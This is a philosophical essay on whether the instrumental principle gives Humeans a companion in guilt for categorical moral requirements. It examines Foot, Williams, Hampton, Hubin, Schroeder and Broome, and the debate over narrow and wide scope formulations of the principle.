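# The companions-in-guilt argument from instrumental to categorical requirements of reason

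## The instrumental principle, Humeans and categorical requirements

Philosophers who study practical reason (reasoning about what to do) disagree about how much of what a person ought to do depends on what she wants. Humeans, named after David Hume, hold that all reasons for action depend on the agent's desires or values. Rationalists, many of whom follow Immanuel Kant, hold that some requirements of reason apply to agents whatever they desire. The disagreement matters most in morality. A rationalist can say that a person who cares nothing for others acts against reason when she harms them. A Humean can call her cruel and try to change her, but must admit that she has no reason to stop if none of her desires or values counts against the harm.

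Many Humeans accept the principle that everyone ought to take the means to their ends. In *Against All Reason*, which defends the Humean side, Stephen Finlay describes an objection from rationalists such as Thomas Nagel, Jean Hampton and Christine Korsgaard. They argue that the principle holds whatever anyone happens to want, so its force cannot come from any particular desire. Humeans who accept it have therefore already accepted a requirement of the kind they claim to find suspect in morality. This is a companions-in-guilt argument, and judging it takes some care because both sides often use the key words loosely.

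### The instrumental principle

Roughly, the instrumental principle is that one ought to take the means to one's ends. A more careful version is that an agent ought either to take the means she believes necessary to her ends or to give up those ends. Philosophers still argue over the exact wording.

Suppose that Ana intends to catch the last ferry home and knows that she must leave her friend's house by nine. At nine she still intends to catch the ferry and nothing prevents her from leaving, but she stays in her chair. Something has gone wrong with Ana, even though she knows everything she needs to know. By the instrumental principle, she ought either to get up or to stop intending to catch the ferry. If she decides at nine that she would rather stay the night, she can stay in her chair without being irrational.

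An end, in this sense, is something an agent intends to bring about, not merely something she wishes for. If Ana had only thought over dinner that it would be nice to sleep in her own bed, the principle would require nothing of her. Finlay describes someone who values world peace but believes that the only means to it is the slaughter of half the world's population. She despairs of achieving peace, but it would be unreasonable to demand that she stop valuing it. The principle also applies to the means the agent believes are necessary, even if she is mistaken. If the ferry company has brought the last sailing forward and Ana, unaware of this, leaves at nine and misses the boat, she is wrong about the timetable but has not violated the principle.

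On another evening Ana leaves on time, but on the road to the quay she passes an injured stranger. Nobody else is around, and if she helps him she will miss the ferry. The instrumental principle requires very little of her here. She can satisfy it by walking past and catching the ferry, or by stopping to help and giving up her plan to catch it. She would violate it if she stayed with him while still intending to catch a ferry she believes she can no longer reach. If she already had the end of helping people in trouble, the principle would bear on her choice, but suppose she does not. Under a moral requirement to help, by contrast, Ana must stop even if she takes no interest in the man.

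### Where reasons come from, and which requirements there are

People often conflate two claims associated with Hume. The Humean claim is that reasons depend on what the agent wants or values, as when Ana has a reason to leave by nine because she wants to catch a train. Instrumentalism is the claim that the instrumental principle is the only basic requirement of practical reason. Finlay separates the two, and one can hold either without the other. He accepts the Humean claim but denies that there is any instrumental requirement, as Hume himself may have done. A philosopher could also hold that the instrumental principle is reason's only requirement and that it does not depend on desire, which would make her both an instrumentalist and a rationalist.

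Mason (2005), in *Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason*, points out that philosophers use "Humean" for quite distinct views. Some Humeans deny that there are any standards of reasoning for action. Others accept such standards but deny that these suffice to move anyone to moral action without some further condition that reason does not supply. The companions-in-guilt argument threatens only Humeans who accept at least one standard, which is why so much of the dispute is about whether anyone can seriously reject them all.

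Neither claim implies that people are selfish. In *Internal and External Reasons*, Bernard Williams, a British philosopher whose work is the starting point for much of the recent debate, counts an agent's dispositions of evaluation, patterns of emotional reaction, loyalties and projects among her motivations, and he hopes that some of these will be unselfish. Not every desire yields a reason, either. On Williams's view, a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes the petrol in front of him for gin has no reason to drink it, though he thinks he does. If Ana cares about strangers, a Humean can say that she has an excellent reason to stop on the road. The two sides disagree about whether she has a reason to stop if she doesn't care and would not come to care however clearly she thought about it.

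### Kant's contrast

For Kant, an imperative is roughly a statement about what someone ought to do or what it would be good to do. In the passage reprinted in LibreTexts' *The Categorical Imperative*, he distinguishes hypothetical imperatives, which present an action as necessary for getting something else that one wills or might will, from categorical imperatives, which present an action as necessary in itself, without reference to a further end. Another translation has "desires" where this one has "willed", and the choice matters because someone who merely wishes for something is required to do little about it.

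"Leave by nine" is a hypothetical imperative for Ana, an "ought" that applies to her because of an end she has. "Help him" is, on Kant's view, categorical. He counted advice about one's own happiness as hypothetical, since he believed that all human beings want to be happy. He also thought that only categorical imperatives raised the difficulty of explaining how pure reason could move anybody without help from desire. *How We Can Be Free*, a 2025 paper on Kant's attempts to give the moral law a foundation, argues that he was mistaken to worry only about categorical imperatives, because both kinds arise from the nature of action itself.

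The label "hypothetical" fits the advice to Ana easily, but it fits the principle behind that advice much less well. "If you want to lose weight, count your calories" applies to people who want to lose weight. But Schroeder (2012), in *Hypothetical Imperatives*, describes an influential reading of Kant by Thomas Hill on which a single general imperative lies behind all the particular ones: take the necessary means to your ends, whatever they are. That imperative, which is the instrumental principle or something very close to it, applies to every rational agent, including both the dieter and the ferry passenger.

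### What "categorical" can mean

Philippa Foot's *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) challenges Kant's contrast between hypothetical and categorical imperatives, starting from the way people use "should". If I tell a traveller that he should take a certain train, and then learn that he is no longer going home, I have to take back what I said. But nobody withdraws a moral "should" on finding that the person addressed doesn't care. Kantians take this to show that morality has a special standing. Foot replies that etiquette has the same feature. The rule that one answers a third-person invitation in the third person still applies to a guest who thinks the rule is nonsense. Likewise, a club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room does not withdraw the instruction on hearing that the member is resigning tomorrow.

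A rude guest may ask why he should follow a rule of etiquette, and repeating the rule does not answer him. The word "categorical" has two senses here. A requirement is categorical in application when it applies to everyone, whatever they want. It is categorical in authority when its force comes from no desire, so that even someone indifferent to it has a reason to comply. Schroeder's comparison with traffic law clarifies the first sense. A driver in Cairo who turns right at a red light neither breaks nor obeys a New York law against doing so, since New York has no jurisdiction over him. Etiquette does apply to the rude guest, and he breaks its rule, but he has no reason to care.

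Foot accepts that morality is categorical in application but doubts that it is categorical in authority. An earlier paper of hers, *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* (1971), presents the challenge as a dilemma. Either people can create reasons just by making up some silly rules and attaching a "should" that ignores everyone's desires, or a "should" of that sort does not always bring a reason with it, and the Kantian must explain why the moral one does. Foot found that defenders of morality tended to insist that it does without proving it. In her view, a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it is villainous but need not be irrational, since irrational actions are those in which a man in some way defeats his own purposes. By that test, Ana in her chair is irrational, but Ana walking past the stranger may not be. The test comes close to the instrumental principle,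 and Foot applies it to people in general without asking whether they want to avoid defeating their own purposes. She did not think her view would destroy morality, since people can care about justice and one another without being commanded to. According to Hacker-Wright's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she later changed her mind about whether moral judgments necessarily give rational agents reasons.

J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) opens with the thesis that there are no objective values, among which he included duties and obligations. Mackie thought that ordinary moral judgments implicitly claim to pick out something "objectively prescriptive", which directs action whatever anyone wants or chooses, and that this claim is false because nothing in the world is like that. Readers have usually taken him to deny that anything is right or wrong. Berker's *Mackie Was Not an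 Error Theorist* (2019) disputes this, counting forty-six places where Mackie's chapter presents its thesis as a denial of objective values and none where it denies moral values as such. On Berker's reading, Mackie thought that moral requirements exist and depend on human concerns. On both readings, he denies that there are demands whose authority is independent of what anyone cares about.

Williams reached a similar conclusion by thinking about explanation. In his example, taken from a Henry James story, Owen Wingrave's family tell him that he has reason to join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and even good deliberation from his existing motives would not lead him to enlist. Williams calls the family's claim an external reason statement, because they take it to be true whatever Owen's motives are. But a reason for action must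 be something a person could act on, and it would then help to explain what he did. The truth of the family's claim alone could not explain Owen's enlisting, since it was supposedly just as true when he had no motive to enlist, though his coming to believe it might. So a defender of external reasons has to say that Owen would acquire the new motive if he deliberated correctly. Deliberation has to start from some motive, though. If it could lead Owen from a motive he already has to enlisting, he had an internal reason all along, and if it could not, it is hard to see how deliberation could give him the new motive. Williams concluded that external reason statements are very plausibly all false.

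Williams added that the question of whether there are external reasons may not be the same as the question about categorical imperatives. External reasons need not be moral, and philosophers disagree on whether "there is a reason for her to do it" and "she ought to do it" are equivalent. His doubt about external reasons therefore bears on a requirement's authority only so far as that authority consists in giving people reasons, which is how Foot understood it too.

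In a third sense, a requirement is categorical in content when it demands a particular end or action. "Help the injured" is categorical in content, and so is the rule about third-person invitations. The instrumental principle is not, because it specifies no end or action. What it requires of Ana at nine o'clock depends entirely on what she is trying to do. Foot, Mackie and Williams do not dispute that moral requirements are categorical in this sense, since all of them can agree that morality demands definite things. The doubt about content is what Korsgaard, in Mason's account, calls content scepticism, the suspicion that purely formal principles of reason cannot by themselves give anyone substantive guidance about what to choose.

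### Companions in guilt

Suppose a town council refuses to license a man's late food stall because it would make noise after ten. The man points out that the pub next door also makes noise after ten, and that the council renews its licence every year. He has argued only that the objection to his stall would also condemn something the council accepts. This is the general form of a companions-in-guilt argument, which relies on the parity premise that the disputed case and its companion share the feature objected to.

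The council can answer in several ways. It can drop the objection, though it need not then grant the licence, since the stall may have other faults. It can stand by the objection and close the pub. It can look for a difference that matters, such as the pub's thick walls. Or it can reply that the man has misunderstood the complaint, which was about amplified music, whereas the only noise from the pub is conversation. In that case the pub is not noisy in the sense the council objected to, so the parity premise is false.

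Humeans object to the moral requirement to help a stranger because it is categorical, but according to the companions-in-guilt argument, the instrumental principle is categorical too. Whether this troubles Humeans depends on the sense of "categorical". They have never objected to requirements that are categorical only in application, meaning that they apply to people whatever their desires, since even the rules of a club can do that. They deny that moral requirements have a force that comes from no desire, so the argument troubles them only if the instrumental principle has that kind of force.

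## The argument that Humeans already accept a categorical requirement

Rationalists who think that the instrumental principle does have that kind of force can set out their case in five steps.

1. Every agent, whatever she desires, ought to take the means to her ends or give up those ends.
2. The authority of this requirement comes from no desire. A desire to take the means to one's ends would be contingent, something a person might happen to lack, and the requirement is not contingent.
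3. So at least one requirement has an authority that comes from no desire.
4. The Humean's objection to moral requirements was that no requirement has an authority of that kind.
5. So the objection fails.

Few Humeans dispute step 1, which is why the instrumental principle makes a good companion. Finlay quotes R. Jay Wallace's remark that it has been widely viewed in the modern era as "the single unproblematic requirement of practical reason". Without this agreement the argument would fail, just as the man with the food stall would not persuade a council that was happy to close the pub. The argument depends mainly on steps 2 and 4, and a Humean can challenge both.

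### Whether the authority comes from a desire

The obvious Humean account of why Ana ought to leave by nine is that she wants to catch the ferry. But if she had intended to stay and cook supper for her friend, she would have had to take the means to that instead. Rationalists ask what explains the requirement common to both cases, that she take the means to her ends. A Humean might answer that evolution has given all of us a further desire to take the means to our ends, whatever they are.

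The rationalist's reply, which Finlay sets out in a note, is that such a desire could only be contingent. Imagine a man, Ben, who was born without it. Ben intends to catch the ferry, knows that he must leave by nine, and stays in his chair with no sense that anything is amiss. If the authority of the principle came from the missing desire, it would have no hold on Ben, just as the timetable has no hold on someone who isn't travelling. Yet Ben looks like a worse case of Ana's trouble, and hardly like a man with an excuse. (Treating the principle as one more desire also threatens a regress, since Ben would need a reason to take the means to satisfying that desire too.)

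Finlay thinks that rationalists draw the wrong conclusion from this. Each case in which someone ought to take the means to an end may depend on a desire for that end, even if no single desire lies behind every case, just as everyone aboard a ferry has a mother though no woman is the mother of everyone aboard. If Ana wants to catch the ferry and misses it, her desire goes unsatisfied, and on Finlay's account nothing else is needed to explain why missing it matters from the standpoint of that desire. The general principle would then be a true summary of many separate facts, with no authority of its own. Finlay also explains why we criticise people whose ends we don't share. Someone watching a crime documentary can adopt the murderer's point of view and say that he should have used a gun, without thinking that reason commanded him to shoot anybody.

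This is a serious reply to step 2, but it leaves part of step 1 unexplained. Ana's mistake seems to be holding the end of catching the ferry while ignoring the means. She could avoid this irrationality equally well by getting up or by giving up the ferry, but her desire to catch the ferry favours only getting up. Finlay deals with this part separately by arguing that nobody can really be guilty of holding an end while ignoring the means, which is a much bolder claim than the point about mothers.

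### How much the argument would establish

Suppose that all five steps hold. Rationalists have drawn conclusions of quite different strengths from them.

The most modest conclusion is that Humeans can no longer call moral requirements impossible on the ground that no requirement could have an authority that comes from no desire. Finlay summarizes the rationalist position in similar terms, writing that once we grant one such norm, there seems to be no principled reason for refusing to allow others. But allowing that there could be others doesn't show that there are any. Foot's challenge about silly rules also remains. If one requirement has real authority, we still need some way to tell which of the other rules said to have it really do.

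Even this modest conclusion would be a bigger problem for some Humeans than for others. Mason describes a strand of Humeanism whose defenders start from a general theory of reasons for action and use it to deny that moral reasons are categorical. If the theory is that all reasons depend on desire, one counterexample refutes it. Its defenders would have to claim instead that all reasons but one depend on desire, and explain why there are no other exceptions. A Humean who merely doubts moral requirements, and has no general theory, would have less to revise.

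A stronger conclusion is that the two kinds of requirement are equally mysterious, so we must accept both or neither. We then can't accept the instrumental principle and reject morality, but we could still reject both. *Hume and instrumental reason* (1998) argues that Hume's own arguments rule out every sort of practical reason, including instrumental reason, and that they can be restated using the core assumptions of modern instrumentalists. A Humean who believes this can reject both and cite Hume in support. Finlay rejects both. Rationalists usually answer that this is absurd, and Finlay quotes Hampton's verdict that Hume's view of reason "defies common sense". The force of the argument therefore depends on how bad it would be to say that Ana violates no requirement at all. Even if it would be very bad, the argument shows only that mystery is no reason to reject moral requirements. We would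 still need a further argument that Ana must stop for the injured stranger.

The most ambitious conclusion is that the instrumental principle presupposes other requirements, so anyone who accepts it has already accepted more than one. Korsgaard defends a version of this conclusion in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, where she argues that there can be no requirement to take the means to our ends unless other principles direct us to adopt certain ends. Finlay partly agrees, but he thinks that if a coherent instrumental norm would need such support, we should conclude that there is no instrumental norm. The further requirements need not be moral. A principle requiring each person to pursue her own greatest good would direct her to adopt an end, but it might not require her to help the stranger lying in the road.

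### Hampton's version

Hampton (1998), in *The Authority of Reason*, gave the argument its most combative form. Richard Healey edited the book after her death in 1996, when two chapters were still sketches. Her opponents are naturalists, who hold that a scientific account of the world has no place for reasons with objective authority, and that the only acceptable reasons work through a person's contingent desires and preferences. Hampton tries to show that their objection to objective authority also applies to reasons to take the means to one's ends, which they usually regard as safe from it.

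Hampton begins by distinguishing an "ought" from the desire it depends on. "If you want to catch the ferry, you ought to leave by nine" applies to Ana only because of something she wants, but the "ought", Hampton says, "is still not the same as a desire". A psychologist could record that Ana wants to catch the ferry without saying anything about what she ought to do. The hypothetical imperative adds that she ought to leave. If Ana does the rational thing and leaves by nine, and we say that the objective authority of the "ought" moved her, then according to Hampton we have given the imperative exactly the prescriptive force that people find so suspicious in categorical imperatives. Naturalists who reject this explanation for categorical imperatives must therefore reject it for hypothetical ones.

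She also disagreed with Kant, who thought hypothetical imperatives were easy to explain and categorical ones hard. In a passage that Schroeder quotes, she replies that hypothetical imperatives carry "the same mysterious objectivity". In the same passage she draws the most ambitious conclusion, that their force depends on some categorical imperative that is part of instrumental rationality itself.

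Hampton's first premise is true, but it doesn't establish her conclusion. A debt is distinct from the person who owes it but can't exist without a debtor. Similarly, an "ought" might be a relation between an action and a desire, distinct from the desire but wholly dependent on it. Her conclusion follows only if the relation has an authority that the desire can't supply.

*The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (Hubin 2001) offers a Humean account on which the relation has no such authority. Hubin is answering a charge he finds in Korsgaard and Warren Quinn, which concerns a slightly different companion. Everyone agrees, he says, that reasons pass from ends to means: if I have a reason to get home, I have a reason to catch the ferry that will take me there. But I must first have a reason to get home. Quinn imagined a man strangely disposed to turn on any radio he sees turned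 off, and could not see how the disposition gave him any reason to do so. Hubin replies that no Humean ever thought a bare disposition was enough, since people are also disposed to fall asleep in meetings and don't value doing so. He suspects, though, that Quinn would have been just as unimpressed if the man also had warm feelings about radios and regretted every one left silent. If so, Humeans seem to need a principle that people ought to bring about their ends, and that principle would bind everyone whatever their ends were. They would find it harder to reject than the instrumental principle, because it comes close to being the Humean theory itself.

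Hubin bases his reply on the work of H. L. A. Hart, an English legal philosopher, who held that a statute is valid when it satisfies a society's most basic legal rule. That rule is itself neither valid nor invalid. People simply accept it, and asking whether it is valid is like asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris is really a metre long. Hubin thinks a person's ultimate ends play the same role. They are brute facts about her, neither rational nor irrational in themselves, and for an action to be rationally advisable is just for it to stand in the right relation to them. In this sense of "ought", people "trivially" ought to take efficient means to their ends. Hubin openly accepts that such an "ought" doesn't tell anyone what to do all things considered. He says he would urge people with the fundamental values of the Nazi party to act against the reasons they have in this sense.

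On Hubin's view, step 1 is true but harmless. The instrumental principle applies to everyone, as the rules of etiquette apply to the rude guest, and neither has any further authority. The instrumental principle's one advantage is that its standard is the person's own values. This view also has a drawback for Humeans. If Ana asks why she should care whether her conduct fits her ends, Hubin can tell her only that it doesn't, and that many of us are interested in whether it does. Humeans who think she must take notice anyway are claiming more than he does, and Hampton's argument still applies to them.

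Schroeder agrees with Hampton that a general imperative to take the means to one's ends would be as puzzling as a moral one. He asks what could have jurisdiction over every rational agent, and how being a rational agent could be enough to put someone under the requirement. Kant could explain a particular hypothetical imperative by the condition it rests on, but an imperative that binds everyone has no such condition. Schroeder avoids the problem by doing without the general law. On his account, each agent has jurisdiction over herself, and by intending an end she commits herself to the means she thinks necessary, until she drops the end. Ana would then be failing to keep a commitment she made.

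Schroeder's account removes the mystery Hampton pointed to, but it does little to help Humeans. The power to bind oneself is not a desire, and Schroeder allows that we may need a transcendental argument (one from what agency presupposes) to show that we have this power. He also suggests that for Kant the power has limits, since people lack the authority to require themselves to lie. A Humean who borrowed his account would have to explain why her version lacks these limits.

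### Hampton's account of instrumental rationality

Hampton also held that an instrumentally rational person wills whichever end is best or strongest in her situation, and that willing an end means staying committed to it in what one does. Suppose Ana thinks catching the ferry is the best thing she could do and wants to catch it, but stays in her chair. On the usual account, she intends to catch it but neglects the means, whereas Hampton holds that she doesn't will it at all, because nobody can will an end while neglecting the means. Her fault, for Hampton, is failing to will the end she acknowledges as best.

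Finlay complains that Hampton's norm is no longer the familiar instrumental principle, which guides someone who already has an end. The two do differ. If Ana judges that it would be best to stay the night, but still intends to catch the ferry and leaves at nine, she satisfies the instrumental principle and violates Hampton's norm. Others have read Hampton the same way. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* cites her book as an example of a thoroughly non-instrumental view. Finlay adds that no true Humean will concede that reason mandates any ends, and that Hampton herself called her norm "metaphysically occult". A companion has to be something the objector already accepts, so Hampton's norm can't serve as one. Finlay's complaint doesn't affect her argument that an "ought" is more than a desire, since that argument applies to the ordinary instrumental principle and doesn't need her own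 account of it.

### The comparison with logic

In *Defending Instrumental Reason*, a reply to Hampton, Mintoff (1998) argues that the normativity of instrumental reasoning is no more problematic than that of deductive reasoning about what to believe. He also argues that we can explain naturalistically how instrumental norms move people, just as we can for deductive norms. He concludes that moral reasoning is more metaphysically problematic than deduction, but instrumental reasoning is not.

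Suppose Ana believes that if the lights on the quay are out, the ferry has gone. She sees that the lights are out, keeps both beliefs in mind, and still refuses to conclude that the ferry has gone. She has made a mistake, and it would be odd to say that it is a mistake only if she wants consistent beliefs. If that is right, the norms of deduction also have an authority that doesn't come from any desire. The Humean who follows Mintoff has then added a second companion in guilt, which strengthens step 3. If the authority of logic does depend on a desire, perhaps a desire for the truth, the Humean again has to explain what to say about someone who lacks that desire. Or logic might be only about what follows from what, and not about how people should reason. But then the instrumental principle can't get its authority over people's reasoning from logic, because logic has no such authority.

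Comparing the instrumental principle to deduction is also a weak defense against Hampton in particular. Her book attacks the assumptions that we can understand instrumental reasons without appeal to objective authority and that the scientific world view needs no such appeal. She thinks the reasoning scientists rely on needs objective authority too, so the comparison doesn't show that the instrumental principle can do without it. Natural selection may well explain why people tend to draw valid inferences and take the means to their ends, but explaining why people conform to a norm doesn't explain why they ought to.

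The comparison does help the Humean in another way. Deductive and instrumental norms concern how a person's attitudes fit together, whereas moral norms tell her what to care about. If that difference matters, a Humean can accept the first two kinds of norm and still doubt the third. But she is then objecting to requirements that are categorical in content, rather than to authority that doesn't depend on desire, which is the objection described in step 4.

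### Objections to morality that the argument leaves alone

Step 4 assumes that Humeans object only to the authority of moral requirements. Many Humeans have other objections, which remain even if they concede steps 1 to 3.

One objection is that a moral requirement may fail to motivate anyone. When Ana ought to get up for the ferry, she already has a motive to get up, because she intends to catch it. When she passes the injured man, she may have no motive to help, and Williams argued that a reason must be something that could explain someone's action. The instrumental principle is a poor companion here because having an end already involves having some motivation. Rationalists dispute the contrast, as *How We Can Be Free* does in Kant's case, and Hampton held that the motivational force of instrumental and moral norms needs the same kind of explanation. They can cite an agent described by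 Hubin, in a passage that Finlay quotes, who values his ends and sees which actions are necessary to them but never feels any motivation to perform those actions. If such a person is possible, instrumental requirements can also fail to motivate. Even so, he has a motive that fails to reach the means, whereas Ana, if she is indifferent to the injured man, has no motive to help him at all. The objection is therefore weaker than it first looked, but a Humean can still press it.

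Humeans also doubt that reason can assess ultimate ends at all. Hubin allows that a person can have good instrumental grounds for getting rid of an end. In his example, Amelia longs for a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother, knows that it is hopeless, and spends so much effort on it that her other ends suffer. She would do better by her own standards if she stopped wanting it. But according to Hubin, a Humean can't say that an ultimate end is irrational in itself. The requirement to help a stranger implies something like this about indifference to him. The instrumental principle never does, so accepting that principle commits nobody to such judgments.

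People also disagree about what morality requires, a point Mackie emphasized. Philosophers disagree about the instrumental principle too, but mostly about its wording. Finlay, for example, rejects three versions because they require something unreasonable, then settles on a fourth. Hardly anyone who accepts the principle thinks that Ana can reasonably go on intending to catch the ferry while she knowingly lets it leave. Moral disagreement is often about the verdicts themselves, as when two people who know all the facts still differ on whether Ana may walk past. A rationalist may have a good answer to that, perhaps that people disagree about many matters on which there is a truth, but it doesn't follow from anything the Humean has conceded about means and ends.

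Hauptli (2013), in *Foot's "Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives"*, summarises Foot as holding that moral imperatives seem to have a superior force because of the way they are taught. A small child who wants a biscuit will push a chair up to the cupboard without any lesson in instrumental rationality, but adults spend years telling her that she simply must share. This explanation gives Humeans a reason to distrust the sense of authority in the moral case that they may not have in the instrumental case, though it doesn't show that moral authority is unreal, since people also have to be taught arithmetic.

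## Whether the principle demands an action or only consistency

Philosophers state the instrumental principle in at least two ways, which can make different demands on the same person. Finlay gives the example of a man whose end is to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary, and who discovers that he can get one only by stealing it. He has neither decided to steal it nor given up the plan. What ought he to do?

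Let E stand for "he intends to give her the ring", B for "he believes that he will do so only if he intends to steal one", M for "he intends to steal one", and O for "he ought to see to it that". The narrow-scope form of the principle is then

(E & B) → O(M)

In words, if you intend an end and believe a means necessary, you ought to intend the means. The "ought" covers only the means. The wide-scope form is

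O((E & B) → M)

You ought to be such that, if you intend an end and believe a means necessary, you intend the means. This "ought" covers the whole combination of end, belief and means.

On the narrow form, the husband ought to intend to steal, because he intends to give her a ring and believes that he must steal one. On the wide form, he ought only to avoid having that intention and that belief without intending to steal. He can do so by giving up his intention to give her a ring, so it doesn't follow that he ought to intend to steal.

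Finlay thinks the narrow form can't be right. People often set themselves an end before they know what it will take, and when the only means turns out to be unthinkable, the reasonable thing is to drop the end. In *Instrumental Rationality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013), Niko Kolodny and John Brunero imagine someone who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If he ought to intend the murder simply because he has this intention and this belief, he has created an obligation to kill just by having them. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping problem. Rippon (2011), in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, starts from the same worry that our intentions would automatically give us reasons, however we came by them.

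Both forms concern what a person intends, not what he manages to do. Finlay's reason is that someone who tries to take the means but falls over because his shoelaces are tied together may be clumsy but isn't irrational. The belief also needs careful wording. In an example from Kolodny and Brunero, a dentist intends to remove a tooth and believes that she can't do it without causing pain. She need not intend the pain, since she can expect to remove the tooth without intending to hurt anyone. But she doesn't expect to remove it without intending to use her instruments, so if she still intends to remove the tooth, she would be irrational not to intend to use them.

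### Hill's reading of Kant

Thomas Hill's 1973 article on Kant is an early defence of the wide form. The general imperative he finds behind Kant's particular ones can be satisfied either by taking the necessary means or by giving up the end. One of Hill's arguments is that on the narrow form, requirements of reason would contradict each other. The husband's end would make stealing a requirement of reason, while the categorical imperative forbade it. On the wide form, the husband can satisfy both by giving up the ring.

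Schroeder (2005), in *The Hypothetical Imperative?*, argues that Kant held the narrow view, on which hypothetical imperatives bind only people who have the relevant end. Kant wrote that only the moral imperative needs a special explanation, because it is the only one that rests on no presupposition. That would be odd if he thought a second imperative also bound everyone unconditionally. Schroeder's later paper adds that Kant never unambiguously refers to "the" hypothetical imperative in the singular, though Schroeder doesn't consider this very important.

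A narrow reading has to deal with the contradictory commands. Schroeder explores the answer that, for Kant, nobody can will an immoral end in the strict sense of "will", so reason never requires immoral means. Kolodny and Brunero object that this leaves Kant without a full account of instrumental incoherence. Kant compares a doctor with a poisoner, and a poisoner who neglects the means to kill his victim is incoherent in the same way as a doctor who neglects the means to a cure. Simon Rippon, in *Were Kant's hypothetical imperatives wide-scope oughts?* (2014), also thinks that Schroeder's answer is incomplete, and that the passages Schroeder relies on are compatible with the wide form.

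This dispute about Kant bears on the companions-in-guilt argument. If Hill is right, Kant already recognised two requirements that bind every rational agent, and he made the mistake Hampton accused him of, which was to think that only one of them was hard to explain. If Schroeder is right, Kant's contrast between hypothetical and categorical imperatives holds up, and a Humean can use it.

### Broome's distinction between requirements and reasons

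John Broome defends the wide form by separating what rationality requires of a person from what they have reason to do. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, explains the distinction by comparing it with logic. Suppose Ana believes a rumour that the ferry has sunk, and that if it has sunk, the harbour is full of rescue boats. These beliefs imply that the harbour is full of rescue boats. But it doesn't follow that Ana ought to believe this, or even that she has a reason to, since she can see from the window that the harbour is empty. She would do better to stop believing the rumour. The requirement applies to her beliefs as a set, so it doesn't follow from the requirement alone that she should hold or drop any particular one.

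Wallace thinks the instrumental principle works in the same way, and he supports this with cases of weak will. Late at night, someone decides against his better judgment to buy a bottle of rum, and he cleverly tracks down the one shop in town that is still open. He doesn't think his end is worth pursuing, and having it gives him no reason to go to the shop. But he has been rational in one respect, because if he had gone on intending to buy the rum while refusing to do what he knew this took, he would have had a further fault besides weak will. Wallace concludes that the principle constrains combinations of attitudes and gives no reason to take the means.

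Broome's distinction leaves open whether people have a reason to keep their attitudes coherent, since a requirement of rationality might or might not bring a reason with it. But the companions-in-guilt argument needs an answer. If the instrumental principle only describes what coherence consists in, then, like Foot's rules of etiquette, it may not by itself give anyone a reason to comply. In that case it isn't a companion for a moral requirement that is supposed to give reasons.

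Rationalists therefore need the stronger claim that people ought to be coherent as such. Kolodny and Brunero explain that this is hard to support because a reason to be coherent would have to bear on beliefs and intentions together, yet reasons for belief seem to concern what is true and reasons for intention what is worth doing. They report three attempts to find such a reason. Jonathan Way argues that having an end one does nothing about wastes attention, as when the husband goes on planning for and keeping track of a ring that he will never give. Michael Bratman argues that coherence is part of governing oneself, and that everyone has an intrinsic reason to do that. Alex Worsnip holds that it is simply fitting to treat incoherent combinations as off-limits when deliberating. A Humean can accept Way's reason, since anyone who cares about anything has a better use for their attention. She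 will want to know whether Bratman's reason holds for a person who doesn't care about governing himself. If it does, rationalists have their categorical authority, but it comes from the value of self-government and not from the instrumental principle alone. Worsnip's answer stays closer to the principle itself, but it gives a Humean no further reason to deliberate in that way beyond its being fitting.

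### Schroeder's objections to the wide form

Schroeder points out that nobody disputes the wide form on a weak reading, where "he ought to see to it that" means only "he will not have done everything he ought unless". On this reading, the narrow form entails the wide one. If the husband ought to intend to steal, he won't have done everything he ought unless he either intends to steal or gives up the ring. But the entailment is trivial. If you ought to post a letter, you won't have done everything you ought unless you either post it or burn it, and nobody thinks that burning the letter is a way of doing part of your duty. Defenders of the wide form must mean more than this, because they say that someone can satisfy the instrumental principle just as well by giving up the end as by taking the means.

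To explain the stronger claim, Schroeder returns to the New York law against turning right at a red light. A driver in New York can avoid breaking the law by not turning, which complies with it, or by leaving the state, which escapes it. If the law had wide scope, it would require drivers in Cairo either to stay out of New York or not to turn right on red, and they would comply with it every day by being in Egypt. That is absurd, because New York has no authority over them. Schroeder has the same kind of doubt about a general instrumental law.

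The comparison suggests that when the husband gives up the ring, he escapes the requirement rather than complying with it. Even if he does, Finlay's example still counts against the narrow form. A driver who is about to leave New York is still forbidden to turn right on red until he crosses the state line. Likewise, until the husband gives up the ring, the narrow form implies that he ought to intend to steal, which is the conclusion that seemed wrong.

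The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* traces another difficulty to earlier papers by Schroeder and to work by Kolodny and others. The combination that the wide form forbids has three parts, so there are three ways to avoid it. The husband can intend to steal, give up the ring, or stop believing that stealing is necessary. If he talks himself into believing that some jeweller will give him a sapphire for nothing, he satisfies the wide-scope principle as fully as if he had given up the ring, but this looks much less rational. Finlay sets this option aside because nobody suggests it is a rational thing to do. That is true, but the wide form as written still permits it.

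A defender of the wide form can answer that the husband breaks a different rule. He ought not to believe things without evidence, and the instrumental principle need not condemn every fault a person can commit while satisfying it. This seems to me right as far as it goes, though it doesn't explain why changing the belief seems so unlike a response to the original problem. Another answer is to rewrite the principle. Way, in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, defends a version on which the requirement is to intend the means or else not intend the end, and Schroeder represents his view in a form that comes to this:

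B → O(E → M)

Given the husband's belief, he ought either to intend to steal or to give up on getting the ring. Changing the belief would no longer count as compliance. This form serves the companions-in-guilt argument as well as the fully wide one does, because it binds anyone who has the relevant belief about means, whatever she wants.

The wide form also has trouble with ends that a person cannot give up. Suppose the husband is so obsessed with the ring that he can neither abandon his intention nor change his belief. Then he can be coherent only by intending to steal. If he ought to be coherent, and people ought to take the necessary means to whatever they ought to do, then he ought to intend to steal after all. Bratman would reply that someone who cannot revise his ends is no longer governing himself, so his reason to be coherent lapses. Brunero objects that a man might not know he is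 stuck. He might reflect carefully, decide to go ahead, and seem to govern himself as well as anyone does.

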